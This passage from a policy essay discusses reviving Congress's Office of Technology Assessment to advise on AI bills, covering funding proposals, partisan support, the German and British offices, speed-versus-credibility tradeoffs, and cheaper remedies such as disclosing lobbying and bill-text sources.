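| Request to restart OTA, 2025 | Begin rebuilding the old office | $6 million |
| Congressional Office of Technology, 2026 bill | Two-week answers and longer studies | None specified |
| Tech FUTURES Act, 2026 draft | Ten-year authorisation for GAO's team, with briefings, forecasts and a fellowship | $13.4 million |
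| Zach Graves's estimate of an OTA equivalent, 2026 | Much the same work as OTA, adapted to a Congress that relies less on committees | About $100 million |

The GAO figure must be a supplement. Spread over 157 people it comes to about $85,000 each, which wouldn't cover salaries and overheads.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by appointing a board and funding it. Congress has repeatedly failed to provide the money, and a new statute without funding wouldn't fix that. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final act left it out. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for $6 million in a letter about the 2026 budget and recalled an earlier attempt that had passed a committee by voice vote but was dropped from the final law.

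Support for a revival also leans left. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025), a newspaper, reported that 34 House Democrats had endorsed the letter. Two of the recent arguments for rebuilding the office, Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) and Tudor's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026), appeared in left-leaning magazines. Graves, a supporter, had worried years earlier that mostly Democratic backing could politicise a revived office. It helps that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has put his name to the new bill. But the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and a Democratic House that created the office on its own would give it the one-sided backing that worried Graves.

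### Germany and Britain

Some parliaments kept their technology offices. Transformer reported that Germany's, which is modelled on OTA, produced one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, within six months of ChatGPT's launch. The study explained how language models work and how they might affect fields such as education and health. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a short briefing on its policy implications the next month. The UK's better-known AI Security Institute is part of the government, not Parliament.

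The German study went deeper than GAO's explainer and came out at about the same time. It is harder to say whether members used any of these documents. Nobody seems to have traced any amendments, questions or votes to the German or British papers, and that is the evidence American supporters of a revival most need.

The comparison would be imperfect even with that evidence. Governments write most bills in Germany and Britain, so a parliamentary office there mainly helps members question a text that civil servants have already drafted. An American office would advise the people writing the bill, while its wording is still open and lobbyists are proposing language of their own.

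### How much an office could change

Supporters and critics alike said the old office's most common fault was slowness. That would be a bigger problem with AI legislation. If a committee had requested a full assessment on the day the draft Great American AI Act was released, it would have received it in June 2027 at the earliest, five months after the bill's successor, the FRONTIER Act, lapses.

A two-week deadline solves the timing problem but gives up the panels and outside review that made people trust the office. Goldman cites research by the science policy scholars David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice has to be credible, legitimate and relevant to the decision at hand, and that most attempts to improve one of these qualities damage the others. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, published a proposal for avoiding this tradeoff. The office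 would keep standing committees of outside experts on subjects such as software and AI, and staff would consult them instead of recruiting a new panel for each study. This would save months, but the same few experts would comment on every AI report for five years or more.

Members can also ignore good advice. The Brennan Center's cautionary example is a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras on the border, on which Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011. Boeing, which built the fence, told Congress that it used proven technology, but the fence never worked properly. The Brennan Center writes that the technical problems appear never to have come up in oversight. But GAO's auditors, who are in-house experts for Congress, testified about the project's delays and risks in 2007 and 2008, and the project still ran until 2011.

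The experiments by Camp and colleagues provide little more evidence that in-house experts would change what lawmakers hear. The legislative staffer's lead over the lobbyist could have been due to chance, and it concerned veterans' bills, on which hardly anyone disagrees.

An in-house office is also a filter. Someone there picks the panel and the reviewers, as Gibbons did for the missile paper, and decides which doubts belong in the summary that most members read. If both parties came to rely on the office, they would share more evidence than they do now, but also its mistakes. In the AI hearings of 2023, most corrections came from a rival witness or a sceptical senator. OTA put people who disagreed with each other on the same panel and did not force a consensus. That was a reasonable protection against shared mistakes, but it would be the hardest part of the old design to keep under a two-week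 deadline.

Expertise alone would not give the office access to what companies know. The 1972 law requires executive agencies to supply the office with information on request and lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Because each party has six seats, a majority requires at least one vote from each side. The board could use this power to demand a laboratory's internal test results. If it were unwilling to do so, the office's scientists would be left asking companies the same questions that committee staff ask now. Borrowing staff from industry for a year would bring in people who know the answers, but they would have the conflict of interest that critics see in privately funded fellows.

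Several of the disputed clauses in AI bills depended on legal wording rather than science. Judging whether "the controlling factor" exempts most hiring software takes a lawyer with time to study the phrase, not a chemist or a machine learning engineer, and the overloaded House drafting office has few such lawyers. For clauses like these, a few million dollars would probably help more there than in a technology office.

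### Cheaper remedies

Some remedies need little or no money, such as publishing where a bill's words came from. In 2019 the House Natural Resources Committee posted a draft environmental justice bill on an online platform called POPVOX, where anyone could read it and respond without hiring a lobbyist. According to the Brennan Center, about half of the comments made it into the final text. Sponsors could also name whoever supplied their text, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan did with Workday in California. The House drafting office could ask for the source whenever a staffer uses its "formatting only" track. A sponsor could still leave out a suggestion made over the phone.

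Fuller lobbying disclosure would make some of those suggestions public. Canada already requires lobbyists to file monthly reports of certain conversations with senior officials and to name the official. Congress could go further and ask for the client's position on each bill and a copy of any briefing paper or draft text exchanged. Competitors and researchers could then check the material. Companies would probably put less in writing and say more in conversation, and the paperwork would burden small advocacy groups most. Disclosure would also come late under the present quarterly schedule, since a paper that a lobbyist handed over in early April would not become public until late July.

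The easiest remedy is to put qualifiers in writing next to the claims they apply to. A committee chair could require every witness statement and staff memo to list, under each technical claim, who ran the test, under what conditions, and what the testers were unsure of. In the hypothetical case of Model K, the memo would have read "31 percent with expert hints, about 5 percent without". A drafter who saw both numbers would have had trouble writing a 30 percent threshold into law.

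Such a rule would not stop a memo writer from choosing the wrong study and describing it carefully. It also suits a company that wants delay, and people learn to fill in boxes with boilerplate. GAO's team could counter the boilerplate now by comparing a few randomly chosen memos with the original papers, which would take much less than two weeks.
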